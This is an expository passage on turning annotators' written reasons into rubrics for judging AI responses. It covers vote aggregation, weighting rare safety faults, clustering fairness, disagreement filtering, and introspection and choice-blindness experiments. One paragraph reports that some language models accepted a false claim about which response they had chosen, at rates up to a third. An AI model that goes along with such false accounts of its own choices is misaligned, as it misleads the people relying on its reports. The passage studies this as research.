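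When a response must meet every requirement on a list, voting on each requirement separately is more lenient than voting on the response as a whole. A majority that thinks the response meets them all also thinks it meets each one, but different majorities can think it meets each one without any majority thinking it meets them all. Kornhauser and Sager report a matching result by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who found that voting on the whole is at least as good at avoiding false acceptances, while voting on the reasons (here, the requirements) is at least as good at avoiding false rejections. A developer who worries most about letting unsafe responses through therefore has a reason to keep a direct vote on the whole response.

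The best remedy is to combine the criteria separately for each annotator and count votes only at the end. In the first example, this gives one vote for A and two for B. But it requires each annotator's verdict on every criterion, which a rationale of a few sentences seldom contains. Without those verdicts, a developer can at least keep the preference labels and inspect the pairs where the rubric contradicts them. Such pairs are common enough to matter, since the two combination rules that Clifford and colleagues compared disagreed on more than a quarter of new comparisons.

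### Frequent reasons and decisive reasons

Many condensation methods favour reasons that come up often, but the number of mentions depends mainly on how often responses differ in that respect:

share of rationales that mention a reason = share of pairs that differ on it × share of those pairs in which the annotator mentions it

If 80% of pairs differ in clarity and annotators mention it in three quarters of those, clarity appears in 60% of rationales. If only 5% of pairs contain a dangerous error and annotators mention it every time, such errors appear in 5% of rationales. These frequencies don't show which reason would decide the preference if the two conflicted.

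Suppose 100 rationales about health advice each give one reason. Sixty cite clarity, 35 cite detail and five cite a dangerous dose of medicine. In each of those five cases, the annotator chose the safe response, regardless of its other faults. A rubric weighted by frequency would score two new responses as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | yes | yes |
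| Detailed | 35 | yes | no |
| No dangerous dose | 5 | no | yes |
| Score | | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The rubric picks the response with the dangerous dose. To outweigh the extra detail, the safety criterion would need a weight above 35. To override any combination of the other criteria, it would need a weight above 95, which is nineteen times its current weight.

Weighting by the strength of each preference helps a little. If the annotators had rated all five dose cases "much better" and everything else "slightly better", and each dose case counted three times, as in Wang and colleagues' training method, the safety criterion would have a weight of 15, but Response A would still win, by 0.86 to 0.68.

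A better way to estimate a criterion's weight is to look only at conflicts, pairs in which one criterion favours one response and the rest favour the other. In this example, annotators preferred the safer response in every conflict. Five cases are too few to establish that safety outweighs the other criteria, but a researcher who suspects it does can write 50 more pairs in which the clearer, fuller response contains a dangerous dose, and ask people to choose.

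Developers can also make the criterion a veto, so that any response with a dangerous dose loses. This protects against the error in the table but makes the judge's mistakes more damaging. Suppose one response in 200 is dangerous, and the judge flags every dangerous response but also 2% of safe ones. In 1,000 responses, it would flag five dangerous ones and about 20 safe ones, so about four in five vetoes would be wrong. A second check on flagged responses would take little work, because few would be flagged.

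### Rare principles and the smoothing constant

A rare reason may not even reach the rubric. The scoring formula of Bell and colleagues adds 9 to the denominator, so a principle that is right in all 5 of its relevant cases scores only 5/14, or 0.36. The outline principle in the earlier example was right in only 130 of 200 cases but scored 130/209, or 0.622. A perfect principle needs 15 relevant cases to beat that, since 14/23 is 0.61 and 15/24 is 0.625.

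There is a good statistical reason for some penalty. A principle unrelated to people's choices has a one in 32 chance of being right five times out of five. If each of Bell and colleagues' 622 clusters had produced such a principle, and each principle applied to five comparisons, about 19 would have had perfect records by luck. If each applied to 15 comparisons, the expected number would be about 0.02.

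The size of the penalty is harder to justify. Adding 9 to the denominator alone treats every principle as if it had failed nine further tests. One could instead treat it as having passed half of them:

adjusted score = (correct predictions + 4.5) / (relevant comparisons + 9)

The rare principle then scores 9.5/14, or 0.68, and the common one scores 134.5/209, or 0.64, which reverses their order. A perfect principle would need only four cases to win. But about 39 of 622 worthless principles would pass that test by luck, which is several times as many principles as a short constitution contains.

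Five comparisons provide little evidence under any formula. The practical remedy is to treat a rare, accurate principle as a hypothesis and collect more comparisons to which it applies. If the principle is right in 45 of 50, it scores 45/59, or 0.76, under the original formula.

### Proportionally fair clustering

Grouping similar remarks can also erase a minority's concern. Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019) give a formal guarantee against this in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, where *k* centres must represent *n* points. They treat any group of at least *n*/*k* points as large enough to deserve its own centre. A set of centres is therefore fair if no such group has an unused centre that is closer to every member than that member's nearest chosen centre.

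One example places three parks among three neighbourhoods of equal population. One neighbourhood is a large suburb, and the other two are small, dense districts close together. The usual method, k-means, minimises total squared distance, so it puts two parks in the suburb and makes the dense districts share one. This is unfair by this definition because each district holds a third of the people and would be better off with its own park.

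The same could happen with written remarks. Comments on formatting might vary widely in wording, while "don't lecture me" and "don't dismiss me" have similar embeddings. K-means could then split the formatting comments into two clusters and merge the other two complaints into one, which would give the rubric two criteria on formatting and a vague one about respect.

The Greedy Capture algorithm grows a ball around every possible centre at the same speed. When a ball contains *n*/*k* points that are not yet assigned to a chosen centre, the algorithm chooses that ball's centre and removes those points. Balls around chosen centres keep growing and absorb any remaining points they reach.

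A perfectly fair set of centres does not always exist. Suppose three points must share one centre, any two of them could demand a different one, and their distances to three candidates run in a circle:

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Point 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Point 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the algorithm chooses centre 1, points 1 and 2 are both at least twice as close to centre 3. The other two centres have the same problem. Greedy Capture guarantees that no entitled group has a centre available that is more than 1 + √2, or about 2.41, times closer to all its members. Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, showed by computer search that no method can guarantee a factor below 2.1508. This gap probably matters little in practice, since Chen and colleagues consistently found nearly fair solutions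 on real data.

For rare faults, the required group size is a much bigger limitation. With 1,000 remarks and ten criteria, a group needs at least 100 remarks to qualify for a criterion. Five remarks about a dangerous dose would qualify only if the list had at least 200 criteria. Chen and colleagues consider the size requirement an advantage because it keeps outliers from distorting the result.

Proportional fairness can even do worse than k-means here. In another of their examples, six points are grouped around three centres. Two points sit at one position, two at a position nearby, and the last two are far from everything, including each other. The fair solution gives each pair its own centre, which leaves one of the distant points far from any centre. K-means gives the two pairs a single centre and each distant point its own. If one pair were remarks that a reply was "curt", the other pair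 remarks that it was "abrupt", and the distant points remarks about a dangerous dose and a reply in the wrong language, most developers would want the k-means result.

Bell and colleagues used the method for survey statements and advised against it for rationales. A survey statement represents its writer's own priorities, but a rationale also depends on the prompt, and an annotator may never receive a prompt that touches on their most serious concern. Even for the survey, they kept only five principles, and the guarantee no longer holds after that selection.

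Proportional fairness is therefore a sensible remedy for values that a sizeable minority holds, if each person contributes equally to the pool. For rare, serious faults, a developer would do better to reserve places on the list.

### Opposite reasons in the same cluster

"More detail" and "shorter" are opposite reasons for preferring a response, but both are about length. Nvidia's keyword count for HelpSteer2 groups "concise", "brief", "detailed" and "thorough" under verbosity and reports one total. That total shows how often annotators mentioned length, but not whether they wanted longer or shorter responses. An embedding model may also fail to separate opposite preferences, because annotators often express them in very similar sentences.

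Suppose 50 prompts ask for an explanation and 50 ask for a single fact. Annotators prefer the longer response in 90% of the first group and the shorter one in 90% of the second. "Prefer the longer response" is then right in only 45 + 5 = 50 of the 100 comparisons, and so is "prefer the shorter response". A method that tests principles for accuracy would discard both, even though annotators' preferences about length are strong and predictable within each group.

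If 70 of the 100 prompts ask for explanations, "prefer more detail" is right in 63 + 3 = 66 cases and probably stays on the list. Its overall accuracy doesn't show that it is wrong on 90% of the factual questions.

Stating when the rule applies fixes the example. "Prefer more detail when the user asks for an explanation" is right in 90% of the cases it covers. The rationale often contains such a condition, or the prompt makes it obvious. However, Grounded Constitutional AI can drop the condition at two steps, when a model rewrites the rationale without its specifics and when a model summarises the cluster under instructions not to highlight "contextual details".

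A pipeline could record each reason with a direction and a condition, merge only reasons that match on both, and drop a condition only if tests show that the principle works without it. This leaves fewer comparisons for each principle. A principle that is right in 18 of 20 cases scores 18/29, or 0.621, under the smoothing formula, just below the 0.622 of the vague principle that was right in 130 of 200. A method that preserves conditions therefore needs either a smaller penalty for principles with few comparisons or much more data.

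### Removing disagreement from the data

Some written reasons are lost before condensation begins. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those labels spanned more than two points. Labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, would be reduced to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped along with its written reasons. This rule removed 10% of tasks.

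The team then averaged the three labels and dropped the 22% of tasks whose average rounded to zero. A pair labeled −1, −1 and 1 would be dropped, even though two of its three annotators preferred the first response. Nearly all of the rise in kappa came from the first filter, which raised it from 0.489 to 0.843. The second raised it to 0.878.

Keeping only similar labels raises agreement almost automatically. If five annotators each flipped a coin to choose between two responses, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three most similar answers would produce perfect agreement on every pair. The filter can also hide a serious split. Suppose two annotators give −3 and the other three give 1, 2 and 2. The filter keeps the last three, and their average rounds to 2, or "better". The final label doesn't show that two annotators thought the other response was *much* better.

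The filter is clearly useful for training a reward model, because some labels are mistakes and pairs without a clear winner offer little to learn from. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on the filtered data ranked first on its benchmark in October 2024. Most of the dissenting reasons are also still available, because the full set of justifications includes tied pairs. But the smaller set has only one justification per pair, so a rubric condensed from it can contain only the winners' reasons.

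*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bears on how much of the lost disagreement was error. It examined unfiltered annotations from HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref. In 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. The researchers read samples of such pairs and listed the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

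| Likely cause of disagreement | Share of HelpSteer2 sample |
|---|---|
| Length | 44% |
| Format | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 24% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% |

One prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One reply describes the virtues of PostgreSQL in the first person, and the other displays a command prompt and waits. Both are reasonable readings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve individual taste or unclear prompts. These causes are the researchers' interpretations, on which they agreed moderately (kappa of about 0.58). The results still suggest that the filters remove many real differences, and length, the most common cause, is also the quality for which it is easiest to lose whether an annotator prefers more or less.

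### What explanations reveal about disagreement

Two people can disagree because they noticed different things or because they judged the same thing differently. Only the first kind of disagreement calls for another criterion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines social media posts that some annotators called hate speech and others merely offensive. Annotators highlighted the words that justified their label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap in highlighting was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label. Dissenters apparently saw the same evidence but applied a different threshold for hate speech. A rubric could name the right criterion and still not settle such a case unless it also defined that threshold.

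People who agree may also have different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied annotators who decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study sorted their written explanations into eight types of reasoning and compared four annotators in each of two datasets. In one dataset, agreement on the type of reasoning averaged 0.62 when all four chose the same label and 0.60 when they split two against two. In the other, the averages were 0.76 and 0.56. A single rationale from the winning side is therefore an unreliable guide to why the others chose the same label.

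Some disagreement disappears when annotators are asked about it. When annotators of toxic comments in *ToxiREX* (2026) reviewed cases where their answers differed, they often accepted the other answer as equally correct. Their answers had been identical 34% to 82% of the time, depending on the question. After the annotators corrected errors and the researchers counted compatible answers as agreement, every question reached at least 72%. For preference data, a similar follow-up could ask a dissenter whether the other annotators' reason is mistaken, or true but less important. Calling the reason mistaken would cast doubt on the criterion, while calling it less important would affect only the criterion's weight.

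*Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation among annotators, which a model can learn, from random variation. Wang and colleagues' filters treat both alike. Zhang and colleagues show that averaging can hide the systematic part. They trained a reward model on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings, and its scores barely distinguished agreement from strong disagreement. The model scored two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

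Their remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each response and learn from every annotator's label. This improved the separation of contested pairs from agreed ones by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rubric could similarly list, for each criterion, the share of annotators who endorsed it and the share who wanted the opposite.

Whether dissenters deserve that place depends on why their opinions count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who stand in for a system's designers, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who have authority because they represent the public. A developer can reasonably overrule an annotator who misapplies the company's policy. But if annotators represent the public, it is much harder to defend removing a minority's answers because they lower the agreement score.

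### Losses that matter for ranking and for diagnosis

One could defend the loss of information as the purpose of condensation, because nobody can apply 24,698 justifications to a new response and a list that kept every exception would be useless. This defense is convincing if the rubric only has to rank systems and its mistakes are unrelated to which system wrote the response.

Suppose people prefer system S to system T in 60% of comparisons, and a rubric matches their preference 65% of the time, whichever system they prefer. The rubric then picks S in 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of comparisons. S still leads, but the smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. Distinguishing 53% from an even split takes about 1,070 comparisons, compared with about 100 for 60%. Losing a rare criterion does little harm to such a ranking if both systems make the error it covers equally often.

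When mistakes favour one system, more comparisons only make the wrong answer look more certain. If T always writes longer responses, a rubric that has kept "prefer more detail" without its condition will always rank T first, even on a test of mostly quick factual questions, where people would rank S first. Losing directions and conditions can therefore reverse a ranking, and so can losing a veto if one system is more dangerous than the other.

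Diagnosis has almost the opposite requirements. A developer looking for faults reads the verdict on each criterion separately, so a poor combination rule or weight does no harm. But the developer won't see a fault that no criterion covers, and a criterion without its condition can lead them to fix the wrong thing. Pooling users who disagree also causes problems. If half of them like long answers and half dislike them, a low score for length does not indicate a fault that one change could fix.

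For diagnosis, a developer can avoid much of this loss by linking each criterion to the rationales behind it, including those from outvoted annotators. The short list of criteria is then enough for scoring, and someone who sees a low score for "appropriate length" can check whether people complained about padding or missing steps.

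## Experiments on whether written reasons match the causes of a choice

Tracing a rubric criterion back to annotators' rationales shows why they chose as they did only if the rationales are accurate. An annotator might prefer a reply because they read it last but explain the choice by praising its clarity. The rubric would then include a criterion that had nothing to do with the choice. Psychologists have tested the accuracy of such explanations since the 1970s, usually by manipulating one cause of a choice and checking whether people mention it.

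### Stockings, an accent and a missing passage

The best-known test came about partly by accident. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, tried and failed to influence shoppers' judgments through the smell of garments, but noticed that the garments' position affected those judgments. Interviewers asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality, and then asked why. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned its position, and when the interviewers asked whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it. Another 378 people, who compared four different nightgowns, also favoured the right-hand side.

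Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. An annotator who reads two responses in order could do the same, and HelpSteer2's annotators preferred the second response slightly more often.

A developer can measure the effect of reading order without relying on annotators' written reasons. Suppose a random half of the annotators read response A first and 45% of them prefer it, while the other half read it second and 55% of them prefer it. Sampling error aside, reading order decided the choice for at least 10% of annotators. If those annotators' rationales discuss only the content of the responses, they omit a cause of the choice.

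People also name causes that had no effect. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

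Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their own judgments by applying common beliefs about causes instead of remembering how they thought. Such explanations will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, such as a wrong date in a chatbot's answer. The order in which an annotator reads the answers is a much less plausible cause, and the same may be true of style and flattery, which HelpSteer2's annotators hardly ever mentioned.

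In their experiment on first impressions, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold and rigid in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, while most who saw the friendly version found them attractive. The students who disliked him said that these features had lowered their opinion of him, but their opinion of him had actually lowered their ratings of the features. An annotator who dislikes a reply overall might also find its formatting cluttered and then cite the formatting as the reason. A rubric based on that explanation would penalise harmless formatting.

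Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their experiments. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The influences they studied were often not the main cause of a judgment, so some participants may have been right to name something else. The researchers also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The experiments therefore show that people make such errors, but not how often they make them in ordinary explanations.

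### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stocking study shows an error only in the group as a whole, because any single shopper might have chosen the rightmost pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe Nisbett and Wilson's article as perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but note that no experimental programme had continued its work. They had already devised a method that could detect the error in individuals.

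*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. On some rounds, the experimenter then handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of those rounds, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when the researchers included every later sign of suspicion. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. The researchers call this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

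Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Some participants invented reasons to fit the photograph they were holding, citing features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others remembered features of the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, even though the face in the photograph they were holding was solemn.

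### Choice blindness among annotators

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the method to AI responses. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of responses to a prompt. The pairs came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and each response was 50 to 500 characters long. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one response under a heading that identified it as the participant's selection, and asked them to justify the choice. On four of those ten pages, the response was actually the one the participant had rejected. The page had no label, such as "A" or "B", that participants could compare with the earlier screen.

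Participants did not report the swap in 182 of 200 trials (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one. Wu then had language models compare each justification with both responses, without telling the models whether the participant had noticed the swap.

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
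| Fits the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Generic | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One prompt was about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this response for "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness. A condensation method would probably turn that rationale into a sensible criterion about accuracy, and readers could not tell from the criterion that it came from praise for an error in a rejected response.

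The study shows that people can write a specific reason that could not have caused their choice. The justifications they wrote after unnoticed swaps resembled ordinary ones in length and writing time, so a developer could not filter out invented reasons by either measure. The 91% figure does not estimate how many ordinary rationales are false, because annotation platforms do not normally swap the responses.

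Of the 111 justifications that were specific enough to trace to one response and did not report the swap, 69 (62%) fit the response the participant originally chose. The page no longer displayed that response, so these participants must have written from memory, which is evidence in favour of rationales. But a remembered feature is not necessarily the cause of a choice. Someone could remember the details about Columbus and still have chosen the response for its length. In ordinary annotation, the response on the screen is also the one the annotator chose, so a remembered reason and an invented one look the same.

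Some participants probably noticed more than they reported. Nine who had objected to none of the swaps later described the trick in a questionnaire, and 40% of all participants showed some form of awareness. Those who noticed a swap but didn't report it may have been reluctant to complain or may have blamed a technical fault.

The sample is small, and its 200 trials provide less information than one trial from each of 200 people would. The published 95% interval for the share of unreported swaps, 86.2% to 94.2%, appears to treat every trial as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The text was unfamiliar, the stakes were low, and many choices may have been close, in which case participants would have had little to remember and little reason to object to a swap. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

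Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both responses on the screen, which would make a swap much easier to notice. A swap would presumably also be harder to miss for experts like those in Lv and colleagues' study, who read two long reports in full before comparing them. The breakdown of justifications also depends mainly on language models. A second group of models audited the category of justifications that fit the swapped response and reclassified 13, a large number for a category that now contains 42.

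Language models are not an obvious replacement for human explainers. Wu had 15 models, all now old, choose a response and explain why, and then thanked them for choosing the other one. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. Some of the successful models may have caught the error only by rereading their own explanations. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give only its choice, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still almost always rejected the false statement without their explanations.

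### Writing the reasons before the choice

Every justification in Wu's experiment came after the choice, so the results do not show whether reasons are more accurate when people write them beforehand or while reading. Wu recommends tests of procedures in which annotators state their criteria before choosing. This order would prevent them from inventing criteria afterward to defend a choice, but it might also change what they choose.

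Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found such a change when 49 students tasted five strawberry jams. Expert tasters had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to JoVE, a video journal that has published a teaching version of the study. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about how they had chosen their university major. The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for the ratings of students who had not analysed the jams and 0.11 for the ratings of those who had.

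Wilson and Schooler also had 243 students choose between university courses. Some students analysed their reasons first, and others evaluated every attribute of every course, which is close to scoring by rubric. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every attribute made the courses seem more alike.

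The jam study is usually taken to show that easily stated reasons, such as chunkiness, crowd out a good judgment that is hard to explain. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from the book *Open Minded*, gives a reason to be cautious about this interpretation. Most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have been relying on faded memories. Five people in an earlier version explained their reaction to each jam immediately after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to settle the matter.

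The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had just written. Asking annotators to write reasons first could therefore produce rationales that fit their choices well because writing the reasons changed the choices. Even if the rationales are accurate, this is a problem when annotators stand in for ordinary users, who decide which answer they like without first writing an analysis. Choices probably change most on unfamiliar topics, since Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) report that giving reasons shifts attitudes most when people know little about what they are judging.

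Giving reasons improved people's judgments in a different kind of task, rating how relevant web pages are to a search. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, Tyler McDonnell and colleagues (2016) collected about 10,000 of these ratings from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some workers also had to copy a short passage from the page to support their rating. Ratings with a supporting passage were more reliable, and experienced workers took no longer to produce them. Mucahid Kutlu and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* and again found that giving reasons improved the labels and took almost no extra time.

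These results are consistent with the jam study. The evidence for a page's relevance is on the page, and a worker who has to find it will probably read more carefully, whereas a jam taster has no passage to look up. Workers also copy passages to support a verdict, not to report how they reached it, and could find a good passage after guessing. So requiring a rationale can improve the labels even if the rationale does not describe what caused the choice. For AI responses, the method should work best for faults that an annotator can quote, such as a false statement, and less well for a preference between two tones.

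### When people can report their own thinking

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argue that people can accurately report the information they are attending to. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem reports such information, and someone who recalls a short task immediately afterwards can often still retrieve it. But when people are asked to explain *why* they did something, they have to infer any reason they never had in mind, and explaining can also change how they do the task.

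Many preference datasets collect no explanations, and those that do mostly collect this less reliable kind, written after the choice. An annotator who thought aloud might remark that a reply "doesn't answer the second part" and then choose the other one. The remark would show that the annotator noticed the omission before choosing, which a later rationale cannot show. It would not prove that the omission decided the choice, and many remarks made while thinking aloud would have no effect on the choice. The notes that Lv and colleagues' experts wrote before reading are closer to thinking aloud than ordinary rationales are, but they record what the experts expected to matter, not what they noticed.

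Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller criticised Nisbett and Wilson in 1978, arguing that some of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. They reanalysed one study and found clear evidence that people did have access to their own mental processes. They urged researchers to ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it. The design of the experiments also put participants at a disadvantage, because a shopper who sees the stockings in only one arrangement cannot know what they would have chosen in another, whereas the researcher can compare many shoppers. According to Wikipedia's article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson granted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

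A more recent paper, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that psychologists have confused a decision process with its causes. Suppose that the last pair of stockings really did seem softer because the shopper handled it last. "It seemed softer" would then be a true report of the shopper's thinking, even though the shopper did not know why it seemed so. This is a fair defence of introspection, but a rubric criterion that rewards softness would still fail to predict the next choice, because the same shopper would find a different pair softest if the interviewer rearranged them.

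### Stated weights and inferred weights

Even people who name the right criteria may misjudge how much each one matters to them. Researchers test this by asking people for weights and comparing the answers with weights inferred from their choices. The usual model is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but each option's score is now a weighted sum of its attributes:

A's score − B's score = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

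Here a₁ and b₁ are the two options' values on the first attribute, and w₁ is the weight that the person's choices imply for it. If an annotator says they value accuracy and clarity equally but nearly always picks the more accurate response when the two conflict, the inferred weight for accuracy will be much larger than the one for clarity.

In a 1971 review of early comparisons of this kind, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people tended to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate their reliance on a few major ones. A rubric that took its weights from such statements would spread them too evenly. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives a typical correlation of 0.40 to 0.70 between weights obtained in different ways, such as stated and inferred ones. Squaring those correlations implies that stated weights would account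 for 16% to 49% of the variation in inferred ones.

Some experiments found a weaker match between reasons and choices. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% put first the attribute that a model of their choices weighted most heavily, compared with about 11% expected by chance. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, so some participants' rankings may have been more accurate than the model's estimates.

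Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable result in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic for homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

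Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated how accurately people can explain their choices because they assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes. Only 40% of participants did so. The others used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute, and a model that ignores these shortcuts can infer the wrong weights.

Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain themselves by applying common beliefs, as an outsider would. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for estimating the weights accurately. The participants were still clearly more accurate than the observers, and their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the inferred weights for homes and five times as much for films. They apparently knew something about their choices that observers could not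 work out. Their accuracy surprised many specialists; 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified which of three shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% expected from guessing. If annotators are similar, a developer could ask them how important each criterion is but would have to infer the combination rule from their choices.

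Participants in the experiment had an easier task than annotators who write rationales. They were given all nine attributes, told at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and asked for weights only after 100 choices. An annotator with a blank text box has to work out which features mattered, often from a single comparison. "Accurate" and "helpful" are also much vaguer than the size of a home, which may be why people's reported reasons did not improve the predictions in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. The results suggest asking annotators to rate a fixed list of specific criteria at the end of a session, in addition to explaining single choices.

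### Choices without a settled preference

All of these comparisons assume that people have a fairly stable preference to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations do not reflect such a preference. Some annotators have no real opinion and answer because the task requires it. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice. Annotators may also misread the task or interpret words like "helpful" in different ways.

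One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which thought came to mind. The participant could sincerely explain either rating, and the two explanations could lead to opposite criteria.

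The team examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% of these cases to the lack of any real preference and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. These percentages depend on the researchers' interpretation and describe only cases selected for inconsistency, not all annotations. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, annotators scored pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, but these cases came from only three pairs.

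Ghafouri and colleagues then compared consistent and inconsistent PluriHarms annotators and found that the consistent half rated prompts as more harmful by an average of 13.2 points out of 100. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reportedly flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation in the paper's appendix with five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. The 17 changes would be about 11% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. The 18.6% figure matches the two counts combined, 28 out of 150, so it may overstate the effect of filtering.

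The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much an annotator's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. An annotator who carefully distinguishes mild prompts about self-harm from extreme ones will appear less consistent than someone who rates them all 95. Filtering may therefore remove some people for making finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

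Their practical recommendation, to repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items with at least 20 others in between, is more convincing. For a project with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, a 5% repetition rate would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. A developer who collects rationales could also ask for those again. If an annotator makes the same choice but gives an unrelated reason, the choice may be sound, but a criterion based on either rationale is doubtful. If the choice changes, neither rationale is a good basis for a rubric. Repetition cannot catch a false reason that is given consistently, as when a shopper always picks the rightmost stockings and always praises the knit.

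## Experiments comparing rubric scoring with direct preference by human annotators

A rubric might help people judge well even if some of the rationales behind it are wrong. For example, a criterion about unsupported claims makes annotators look for them, regardless of why someone originally complained about one. An experiment could test this by giving one group a rubric condensed from rationales, asking another group only which response is better, and comparing how well the two groups judge. No published experiment seems to have done this. The nearest evidence comes from studies that compared direct preferences with expert-written rubrics or with ratings on a scale.

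### Finding a standard

Comparing rubric scoring with direct preference requires an outside standard, but for an essay or a legal memo, that standard normally comes from asking people to judge the work, with or without criteria. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, writes that there is no "objective, methodologically independent way" to validate teachers' judgments of student work. If either rubric scores or direct preferences are used as the standard, the other method is wrong by definition wherever the two differ.

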